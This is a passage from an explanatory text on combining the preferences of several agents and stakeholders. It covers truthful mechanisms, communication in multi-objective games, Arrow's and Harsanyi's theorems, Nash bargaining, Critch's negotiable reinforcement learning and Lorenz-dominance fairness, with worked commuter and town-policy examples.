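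*Utilitarian mechanism design for multi-objective optimization* (Grandoni, Krysta and colleagues, 2010) presents truthful mechanisms that work with approximate solutions when one objective is to be optimised and the others only have to reach a threshold. One of its problems is to connect a set of points as cheaply as possible while keeping a second total, such as signal delay, within a limit. Rădulescu and colleagues describe the utility in such problems as the value of the main objective if every threshold is met and minus infinity otherwise.

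One important idea in this work is monotonicity, which means that a company that wins a contract at some price must still win if it offers a lower price. The planner can then pay each winner the highest price at which it would still have won. A company that asks for more can't raise this payment and may lose the contract. An approximate algorithm can be monotone even if it misses the optimum. Grandoni and colleagues used truthful algorithms to match the best approximation guarantees known for these problems, which earlier researchers had reached only with algorithms that weren't truthful. But these are specific problems with a particular kind of utility, and a planner for a whole traffic network may have no comparable guarantee.

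As Rădulescu and colleagues point out, truthful mechanisms also need people to state their utilities exactly, which few can do. Comparing options is easier, but a person who understands how the program chooses its questions can mislead it through their answers. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest studying whether active questioning could be combined with truthful mechanisms when the reward vectors are known but the preferences are only partly known. They knew of no work on this in 2019.

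### Announcing actions instead of utilities

Agents may also coordinate without anyone collecting their utility functions. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) let two learning agents with private utilities take turns as leader and follower. The leader commits to an action or a policy, and the follower responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The researchers compared four communication protocols against a baseline in which the agents don't communicate.

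| Protocol | What the leader announces | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative action | Its next action | One policy each, which the follower adjusts after hearing the announcement |
| Self-interested action | Its next action | One policy for leading and a separate reply to each announcement |
| Cooperative policy | The probabilities of all its actions | One policy each, as in the cooperative action protocol |
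| Hierarchical | Nothing, or a message from one of the other protocols | When to communicate, as well as how to play |

They tested these on five games, with 100 trials of 5,000 rounds each. Both agents always receive the same payoff vector. As in the (Im)balancing act, which is one of the five, the row player's utility is the sum of squares and the column player's is the product. Neither that game nor a version without M has a Nash equilibrium under SER. A version without R has one, and the other two have two and three. Röpke and colleagues changed some payoffs from earlier work so that these are exact equilibria. This is the game with two:

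| | Column plays L | Column plays M |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| Row plays M | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

If both play L, the row player gets 17 and the column player 4. If both play M, they get 13 and 6. Without communication, the agents usually ended up at M, which the column player prefers. This is probably because the column player chooses almost at random at first, so the row player sees an average of about (2.5, 1.25) from L and (3, 1.5) from M. M looks better on both objectives, and the row player may never discover what L is worth when both play it.

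Announcing actions helped the agents find L more often, and the cooperative protocols generally made learning faster. Under the self-interested protocol, the agents learned to alternate, with each leader announcing the action from its preferred equilibrium and the other agent following. The average payoff over two rounds is (3.5, 1.5), which gives the row player a utility of 14.5 and the column player 5.25. This is a cyclic Nash equilibrium, in which the agents repeat a sequence of policies and neither gains by changing its own part of the sequence. Röpke and colleagues believe they were the first to see a cyclic Nash equilibrium emerge in this kind of game.

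Alternating between outcomes can be better for every player than any single outcome. In another of their examples, two players whose utility is the product of the two objectives get (10, 2) if both choose A, (2, 10) if both choose B and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Always choosing A, or always choosing B, gives each player a utility of 20, but alternating between the two gives an average of (6, 6) and a utility of 36.

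In the games without an equilibrium, communication couldn't create a stable outcome because the column player could still bring the result back to (2, 2), its favourite. Under the hierarchical protocol with self-interested agents, the row player came to communicate about 80 per cent of the time in these games and the column player about 20 per cent. The column player could already get (2, 2) without communicating, and announcing an action gave the row player a chance to exploit it. In the games with equilibria, some pairs used silence as a signal, with one agent always announcing and playing one equilibrium and the other staying silent and playing another. In other trials, the agents kept whichever protocol had worked early on.

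In these experiments, the leader can't bluff because it has to do what it announced. If Noah says he will take the train and must then take it, his announcement is reliable, but it reveals little about how much he values time. The cooperative protocols also rely on a designer to make each agent use the same policy when it leads and when it follows. A selfish agent would have no reason to accept that requirement.

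### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Agents can also learn from what others do. Röpke and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents in multi-objective games benefited from modelling their opponents. They also cite a study which found that modelling how an opponent learns can drastically change how learning proceeds. A model of an opponent's policy predicts what it will do now, while a model of its utility function could also predict what it will do if prices change.

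A choice can rule out possible weights, just as an answer to a question can. For example, if commuter Y's utility is linear and Y takes the train even when a shared taxi would cost only 10 euros, Y's weight on cost must be above 0.8.

But someone who knows that others are watching can mislead them. Suppose X, whose weight on cost is 0.5, always takes the taxi, and Y's true weight is 0.7. Y would willingly share the taxi for 10 euros, which gives Y a utility of −10. If Y takes the train instead, X may conclude that Y cares much more about money than Y really does. A commuter with a weight of 0.9 would pay at most about 7.22 euros for a shared taxi, so X might offer to let Y pay only that much. Y loses 2.5 points of utility for each day of pretending and gains about 1.9 from each cheaper ride afterwards, so two rides more than make up for one day on the train. Lying therefore requires a larger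 sacrifice when agents observe behaviour instead of asking questions, but it can still benefit the liar.

### Training with everyone's weights

In *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the fact that agents often learn in a simulator before anyone uses them. During training, a shared network receives every agent's observations, actions and weights. Its attention layer calculates how much each other agent matters to a given agent's rewards, and the network uses this to estimate a vector of future rewards for each agent. The agent then adjusts its policy to raise the weighted sum. After training, the agents no longer need the shared network, and each acts on its own observations and preferences without communicating.

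They tested the method on nine tasks. Four come from MOMAland, the open-source benchmark by Felten and colleagues. In Surround, agents must surround a target without colliding. In Escort the target moves in a straight line, and in Catch it tries to get away. In Mountain Walker, several walking robots must carry a package quickly while keeping it steady. The other five are movement and communication tasks in a simple two-dimensional world, with energy use as a second objective.

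The table shows the agents' average utility on the MOMAland tasks over ten training runs.

| Task | Single-reward method | Own weights only | All weights visible in use | Agent attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 397.8 | 161.0 | 255.9 | 528.1 |
| Escort | 316.0 | 290.0 | 569.9 | 613.8 |
| Surround | 405.4 | 225.7 | 436.1 | 615.7 |
| Mountain Walker | −100.9 | −102.4 | −31.4 | −25.8 |

Agent attention had the highest average utility on all nine tasks and the largest hypervolume on six. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results lies between a fixed reference point and the undominated results a method finds. Li and colleagues say agents trained only on their own weights did poorly because they didn't know the other agents' preferences. That may be part of the reason, but there was probably another cause too, because an ordinary method that combines the objectives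 into a single reward did better than those agents on all four MOMAland tasks.

The weights in these tests were also private only in a limited sense. Each agent's weights were a fixed linear function of what it observed, so anyone who knew the function and the observation could calculate them. This could describe a traveller who cares more about speed when running late, but two commuters with different tastes in the same situation wouldn't fit the model. The method also needs true weights during training. If Mia, Noah and Omar had to supply them, they might have the same reasons to lie as before.

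Li and colleagues say their agents approximate a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about what the others know and want. Their tests don't measure this, because a high average utility doesn't show whether any agent could gain by changing its policy.

They also claim to prove that Bayesian Nash equilibrium is inapplicable when weights are hidden and every weight is equally likely. This is hard to accept, since the concept was designed for private information. An agent doesn't need to know the others' weights, only how likely each possible weight is. Suppose each commuter's weight on cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that commuter knows it. If Y takes the taxi whenever Y's weight is below $c$, X expects a taxi to cost $20 - 10c$ euros. X then prefers the taxi if X's own weight is below $20/(35-10c)$. Setting this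 threshold equal to $c$ gives $c \approx 0.72$. If both commuters take the taxi when their weight is below 0.72 and the train otherwise, neither can expect to gain by deviating, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with hidden weights. Seeing the others' weights may still make good policies easier to learn.

### Different weights for members of one team

Two papers from 2026 also give agents different preferences, but neither models stakeholders who disagree. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both weight speed heavily, they may crash, and if both weight safety heavily, they both wait. It is better for one to hurry and the other to give way. All the agents share a final goal, such as winning a game. Each has a planner that chooses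 its weights on secondary objectives, and training rewards the planners for the team's success and for choosing different weights.

When two agents had to cover two landmarks, they learned to prefer different ones and succeeded every time, while the best of three standard methods succeeded 80 per cent of the time. On Catch, the success rate was 94 per cent, against 87 per cent for the best standard method. All these figures are averages over three training runs. Wang and colleagues tested only cooperative tasks, which they name as a limitation.

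In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) let the user set one weighting for the whole team. For each objective, the program estimates how much an agent contributed by comparing its action with others it might have taken. Each agent learns from these estimates according to its own weights, which the program adjusts depending on whether the team then does better by the user's standard. On four tasks, the best version had a larger hypervolume than every method it was compared with. But a version without adjustable weights came within 0.4 to 1.6 per cent of it, so most of the advantage over the weaker methods must come from something else, probably the estimates of each agent's contribution.

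In both papers, the program may change the agents' preferences whenever this helps the team. This is harmless when the preferences belong to nobody. But if one of the agents represented Mia, and the program raised that agent's weight on speed because the team then did better, the agent would no longer represent her.

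## Combining several people's utilities

Suppose three residents of the town, Rosa, Sam and Tess, have reported their preferences honestly. Their utilities are linear, with Rosa and Sam giving speed a weight of 0.9 and air quality 0.1, while Tess gives speed 0.1 and air quality 0.9. A, B and C still score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and air quality. The town needs a social welfare function to combine the three utilities into one score. The table shows three candidate functions.

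| | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

A wins under the sum and the product. B wins under the minimum, which counts only the person who does worst.

Now multiply all of Tess's utilities by ten. This changes none of her choices, so they can't show which numbers are right.

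| | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 810 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 40 | 48 | 640 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 90 | 92 | 90 | 1 |

C now wins under the sum and A under the minimum, while A still wins under the product.

A planner might do this without noticing. In the first table, each person's weights add up to 1 by convention. Suppose the planner instead measures everyone's utility in points of speed, by giving speed a weight of 1. Tess would trade nine points of speed for one point of air, so her utility becomes the speed score plus nine times the air score, ten times her original utility. Rosa's and Sam's utilities rise by only a ninth. The sums are then 30 for A, about 49 for B and about 92 for C. If the planner measures utility in points of air, A wins by 181 to 30. Both units are reasonable, and the choice of unit decides which policy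 the town gets.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

To choose between the two tables, the town needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one person's welfare or gains compare with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds. The first concerns levels, such as whether Tess is worse off under A than Rosa is under B. The second concerns units, such as whether Tess gains more from switching from A to C than Rosa loses. The third concerns a fixed zero, such as whether Tess's life under A is above or below some minimum standard.

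| Rule | What it requires | Changes that never affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Comparable units | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a different constant to each person's |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Product | A meaningful zero for each person | Multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number |

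The product therefore avoids the problem of units but depends on where each scale starts. If we subtract half a point from each of Tess's original utilities, the product is 40.5 for A and 56 for B, so B wins. The same change lowers every policy's sum by half a point, so A still has the highest sum.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied what a group can do without any interpersonal comparisons, using only each person's ranking of the options. Majority voting, the obvious method, can produce a cycle. Suppose one of three residents ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the town adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

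Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that no rule can meet together if there are more than two options:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
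- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Most familiar voting methods fail the last condition. In the Borda count, for example, each voter gives three points to their favourite, two to their second choice and one to their third. Suppose three residents rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. B wins with 12 points to A's 11. If those two residents now move C below A, A wins by 13 to 12, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. (The two also have a reason to misreport their view of C.)

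If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, as with the residents' votes on the weight for speed, majority voting doesn't produce cycles, so the town may not need a rule that works for every combination of rankings.

### Adding information about welfare

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to somebody else's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to let a rule use each person's utility function. He then asked what follows from different assumptions about which comparisons between those functions are meaningful.

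Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if we can't compare utilities between people. This is because the independence condition lets the rule use only people's utilities for the two options it is comparing. Suppose Rosa's utilities are 9 for A and 4 for B. If we can stretch and shift her scale freely, we could just as well write 2 and 1, or 1,000 and 0, so we learn only that she prefers A to B. Her utility for a third option, C, would show how large the gap between A and B is relative to other gaps, but the rule can't use it.

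With any one of the three kinds of interpersonal comparison, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. If utility levels are comparable, the group can choose the option with the highest minimum utility, and if units are comparable, it can choose the one with the highest sum. If utilities have a meaningful zero, the group can choose the option that leaves the fewest people below zero and let one person, chosen in advance, break ties. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider such richer information the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

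Comparing utilities between people still requires some basis for the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is a feeling that only the person concerned can experience, and easier if it consists of resources or of things people are able to do. For example, a transplant authority can compare years of life between patients. But these measures may not match what the patients themselves care about, which the utility functions are meant to represent.

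### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't start from interpersonal comparisons. It uses preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory, including independence.
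2. The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If, in addition, somebody strictly prefers the first, so does the group.

The conclusion is that the group ranks every lottery $L$ by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

$$W(L) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}_L[u_i], \qquad a_i > 0.$$

The residents' utilities in the first table show why other rules fail. If these utilities also describe the residents' attitudes to gambles, a coin flip between A and C gives each resident an expected utility of 5. B gives each of them 4, so all three prefer the coin flip, and the third premise requires the town to prefer it too. But if the town scores each outcome by the minimum utility and then averages the scores, the coin flip is worth 1 and B is worth 4, so the town chooses B even though all three residents prefer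 the coin flip.

The town could instead average each resident's utility first and then take the minimum. This gives the coin flip 5, which matches the residents' preference. But it breaks the second premise, because A and C are worth only 1 each, and under expected utility theory a random choice between two equally good options can't be better than either. Using the product instead of the minimum leads to the same two problems.

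The general proof works the same way. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good for the group, so the group's score depends only on the list of expected utilities. Choosing at random between two lotteries averages each person's expected utilities and, by the second premise, averages the group's scores with the same weights. Only a linear function does this for every mixture, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

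For the town, the theorem rules out B. Whatever the weights, B's total is four times the sum of the weights, while the totals for A and C average five times that sum, so at least one of A and C is better than B. C is better than A if Tess's weight is larger than Rosa's and Sam's combined, and worse if it is smaller. Harsanyi's premises guarantee that weights exist but don't determine how large they should be, so they don't settle which of the two is better. Greaves accepts the objection that the argument supports at most a weighted sum, whereas traditional utilitarians gave everyone's welfare equal weight.

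Harsanyi's second argument does lead to equal weights. In it, an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of becoming each person in the group. In the first table, this observer's average utility would be about 6.3 under A, 4 under B and about 3.7 under C. But the observer must first judge whether being Tess under C is as good as being Rosa under A, so this argument depends on interpersonal comparisons. The philosopher John Rawls thought people in such a position would instead choose the option with the highest minimum utility.

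### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose three policies would give Tess welfare levels of 0, 25 and 100, and she finds the middle policy just as good as a coin flip between the other two. Her utilities in Harsanyi's sense could then be 0, 5 and 10, which are the square roots of her welfare levels. Utilitarians add up welfare itself, but if everyone is like Tess, adding up Harsanyi's utilities means adding up square roots of welfare, which gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

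Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen therefore considered the result "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without looking further, while those who used it made little effort to reply. John Weymark later stated the objection formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005), he concedes that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds the reply's normative case insufficient.

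Harsanyi replied that Sen's position amounted to acting as a utilitarian while using words that disguised it. Greaves offers a better defence. People have long had some idea of which lives are better than others, but she argues that "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. She compares it to asking whether one cubic box is "twice as big" as another. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether this means twice the width or twice the volume. Harsanyi could therefore choose the measure derived from gambles without misusing an existing one.

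This is convincing if the figures of 0, 25 and 100 have no independent meaning, but sometimes they do. Suppose they are months of healthy life, and Rosa would value each month equally in a gamble. If we set both women's utilities to 0 for 0 months and 10 for 100 months, the first 25 months are worth 5 to Tess but only 2.5 to Rosa. With equal weights, the town would give those months to Tess because she is more cautious about gambles, even though this choice involves no gamble. Someone could defend that, but only with an argument that goes beyond Harsanyi's premises.

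### Why the theorem needs ESR

Harsanyi's first premise holds for people who use ESR, since they rank lotteries by expected utility. It can fail for people who use SER, because a utility such as the product of the average scores violates independence. The town could still add up such utilities, but Harsanyi's theorem would not justify doing so.

One solution is to treat a longer period as the outcome. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a commuter who wants to stay within a monthly budget and arrive on time at least 75 per cent of the time. This commuter may well satisfy the premise for gambles between whole months, and the theorem can then apply to a utility function for months.

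To use Harsanyi's argument, the planner would have to learn that function from choices between gambles, even for people who will never gamble, because the product of two scores and its square root give the same ranking of guaranteed months. The difference matters when the town adds up utilities. Suppose a change lowers one person's product from 16 to 4 and raises another's from 1 to 10. The sum of the products falls from 17 to 14, but the sum of the square roots rises from 5 to about 5.2.

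### Normalising utilities

A planner who can't compare people's utilities directly could put them on a standard scale. The usual scale gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst 0. For both Rosa and Sam, A is then worth 1, B 0.375 and C 0. For Tess, A is worth 0, B 0.375 and C 1. A has the highest sum at 2, compared with 1.125 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying Tess's original utilities by ten no longer changes the result.

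But as with rescaled objectives, the result now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes closing most of the roads, which would score −40 for speed and 10 for air. Nobody would choose the closure over C, which has equally clean air and faster traffic. On the original scale, the closure is worth −35 to Rosa and Sam and 5 to Tess. Adding it to the list stretches the scale for Rosa and Sam but leaves Tess's unchanged.

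| | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 2.15 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 2.64 |
| Road closure | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C now wins because of a proposal that nobody wants. This breaks Arrow's independence condition and lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. The planner could fix the best and worst outcomes in advance, but would then have to decide how extreme they should be. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options has a similar problem, because adding several near-copies of one policy changes everyone's scale.

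Normalising also ignores how much each person has at stake. The scale runs from 0 to 1 for both Sam and Tess, even if Sam would hardly notice any difference between the policies and Tess has severe asthma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. People's best options can differ greatly in cost, and it may be unfair to treat two people as equally well off when one is content with cheap food and the other is satisfied only by caviar and gets it. If we compare people by how fully they get what they want, those with modest wishes will seem to need less.

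Normalisation is easier to defend as a way of giving people an equal say than as a measure of welfare. An equal say may be enough when people's stakes are similar or nobody can establish what they are. Normalisation is a poor basis for choosing a treatment when one person's life is at stake and another faces only a slight inconvenience.

### The Nash bargaining product

People who can refuse an agreement have another way to avoid comparing utilities. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement:

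$$\max \prod_i (u_i - d_i), \qquad u_i \ge d_i \text{ for everyone.}$$

The list of fallback utilities $d_i$ is called the disagreement point. Because the formula uses gains, adding a constant to someone's utilities changes nothing. Multiplying them by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option still wins. Nash proved that, if people can also agree on lotteries, this is the only rule with four properties. It never chooses an option if another would make someone better off and no one worse off. It treats people in symmetrical positions alike, and its choice doesn't change when someone's utilities are rescaled. Removing options it didn't choose doesn't change its choice either, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

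The two commuters can use this rule to divide their taxi fare. X, whose weight on cost is 0.5, would otherwise take a taxi alone for 20 euros. Y, whose weight is 0.9, would take the train. If X pays $x$ euros of the shared fare, X gains $0.5(20-x)$ and Y gains about $0.9(x-12.78)$. The product of these gains is largest when $x$ is halfway between 12.78 and 20, so X pays about 16.39 euros and Y about 3.61. The factors 0.5 and 0.9 don't affect this split, but they would if the commuters maximized the sum of their gains. Each euro X pays lowers X's utility by 0.5 and raises Y's by 0.9, so X would then pay the whole fare.

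In the town, the result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the fallback is policy D, which scores (3, 3) and is worth 3 to each resident. Tess would then refuse A, while Rosa and Sam would refuse C, so B is the only one of the three that everyone accepts. If they can also alternate between A and C, they can do better than B. The table shows the share of days on which they would use A.

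| Fallback utilities (Rosa, Sam, Tess) | Days with A | Rosa and Sam each get | Tess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 71% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 58% | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Tess gets more in the last row only because she has a better alternative, perhaps a cottage outside the town. If Rosa and Sam could impose A by majority vote, the fallback would be A itself, and Tess would have nothing to bargain with. The Nash product thus relies on what each person can do alone instead of comparing their welfare. This makes sense for companies negotiating a contract but is harder to justify for a council, whose poorest residents may have the worst alternatives.

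### Disagreement about facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In practice, Rosa may support a new road because she expects it to relieve congestion, while Tess may oppose it because she expects it to attract more cars.

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this kind of disagreement can make Harsanyi's premises incompatible. If people's beliefs and utilities both differ enough, a group with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one person's ranking. Harsanyi's stronger premise rules out even that, because it requires the group to side with the others when that person is indifferent.

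*Servant of Many Masters* by Critch and Russell (2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they split the cake evenly, each gets a utility of 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

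A group that gives them equal weight can't share this preference, whatever it believes about the colour. Exactly one of them will get the cake, so the bet is worth 15 on average, while splitting is worth 20. Unequal fixed weights don't help either. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly one-third or two-thirds there is a tie, but no way of breaking it gives both of them 27.

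### Weights that follow successful predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a machine must do if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. After observing $o$, the machine must choose an action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o,a] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o,a].$$

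Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights, and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that owner $i$ assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed, given its actions. The machine estimates each owner's utility using that owner's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, the formula multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The new weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 and 0.1.

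| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The robot therefore carries out the bet. It would do the same if Alice's starting weight were anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11. If both owners had the same beliefs, the formula would multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would stay fixed, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

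The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. The machine acts as if it were unsure whether it was in Alice's world, where her beliefs are true and only her utility matters, or in Bob's. Each observation is evidence about which world it is in. Critch points out that this mixes facts with values in a way that people usually consider a mistake, but the owners would have to accept it to get the most from their agreement.

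Small differences in belief can add up to a large difference in weight. Suppose Rosa and Tess share a system that chooses between A and C every day. They start with equal weights. Neither cares about rain, but Rosa expects 60 per cent of days to be wet and Tess expects 40 per cent. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Rosa's weight to Tess's by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After ten wet days and four dry ones, Rosa has about 92 per cent of the weight, and the system will keep choosing A until there have been as many dry days as wet ones.

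*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with a probability of 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, a run that had a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, under the second owner's beliefs. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had believed this impossible, so that owner's weight dropped permanently to zero.

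The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each point. In the first test, the second owner stayed optimistic until the agent changed direction, when their expected reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment shows how the formula behaves in one small environment, but real owners might stop the agent before it finishes the journey.

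### When unanimity rests on a mistake

Critch developed the theory partly with governments in mind. If two nations can agree on what a shared AI system should do, they have less reason to race each other to build separate ones. But they still have to negotiate most of that agreement themselves, because a machine that serves only one nation also satisfies the formula, with a weight of zero for the other. They have to bargain over the starting weights, taking their fallback options into account.

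The nations must also know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen a photograph of the cake, she should revise her forecast before betting. She might even give up some of her weight to see it. Critch also notes that owners may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

A more basic objection is that a unanimous preference may deserve less respect when it depends on contradictory beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates their chance of winning. No single forecast would justify the fight for both of them. The cake bet has a similar defect, since its utilities will add up to 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake would give 40. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, two of the critics Greaves cites, argue that people have authority over their own tastes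 but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

The strength of this objection depends on whom the machine serves. Two companies that understand each other's forecasts can reasonably agree to a contract that works like a bet. But a council shouldn't give Tess less clean air because she was wrong about the weather. It would do better to forecast each policy's effects from the best shared evidence and use the residents' utilities only to value those effects. This means giving up Harsanyi's third premise where people's forecasts differ, so the council may sometimes reject a policy that every resident prefers.

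To do this, the council has to keep values and forecasts separate in its questions. It can learn about Rosa's values by asking her to choose between traffic and air scores such as (10, 0) and (4, 4). If it instead asks whether she supports the new road, her answer also depends on how much traffic she expects.

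## Fairness between stakeholders

Suppose the town accepts the residents' original utilities as comparable, so that a point means the same for Rosa, Sam and Tess. A gives them 9, 9 and 1, B gives each of them 4, and C gives them 1, 1 and 9. A has the highest sum and B the highest minimum. The sum doesn't depend on how a given total is divided among the residents. B would still have the highest minimum even if A gave Rosa and Sam 900 points each. Most people's views probably lie somewhere between judging by the sum alone and judging by the minimum alone.

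### Lorenz dominance

The Pigou-Dalton principle, a modest requirement named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, holds that an outcome improves if someone better off gives utility to someone worse off, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If Rosa could give Tess 3 of her points under A, the result (6, 9, 4) would be better than (9, 9, 1). The principle doesn't settle whether B is better than A, because in moving from A to B, Rosa and Sam together lose 10 points and Tess gains only 3.

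We can combine this principle with Pareto dominance by sorting the utilities from lowest to highest and adding them up one at a time. If $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility, $u_{(2)}$ the next and so on, the running totals form the Lorenz vector:

$$L(\mathbf{u}) = \big(u_{(1)},\ u_{(1)}+u_{(2)},\ \dots,\ u_{(1)}+\dots+u_{(n)}\big).$$

| | Utilities, lowest first | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9 | (1, 10, 19) |
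| B | 4, 4, 4 | (4, 8, 12) |
| C | 1, 1, 9 | (1, 2, 11) |

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. A and B both Lorenz-dominate C, so C is eliminated, even though it is Tess's favourite and neither A nor B Pareto-dominates it. A and B both remain because B's Lorenz vector has the higher first number and A's has the higher second and third. Rosa's gift to Tess would change A's Lorenz vector to (4, 10, 19), which Pareto-dominates the old one.

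*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) applied this idea to sequential decisions. The approach requires no weights, only a preference for sharing rewards fairly. In such research, each objective usually represents the benefit to one person or group, so a value vector is already a list of utilities.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) used Lorenz dominance to plan a new public transport line in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam (*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*). They divided each city into two to ten groups by house price and measured how much of each group's travel demand the line satisfied. With ten groups in Xi'an, a program that looked for Pareto-optimal policies kept more than sixty policies, while the basic Lorenz version kept fewer than ten. With more than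 four groups, the Lorenz version even had the larger hypervolume, a measure that ignores fairness. This is probably because a smaller set of policies is easier to learn.

The Lorenz version also scored higher on a fairness measure that multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient. That coefficient is 0 when all groups get the same and approaches 1 when one group gets everything. Because the measure combines efficiency and equality, we can't tell from it how much travel was lost by choosing the fairer lines, or how much the worst-served group gained.

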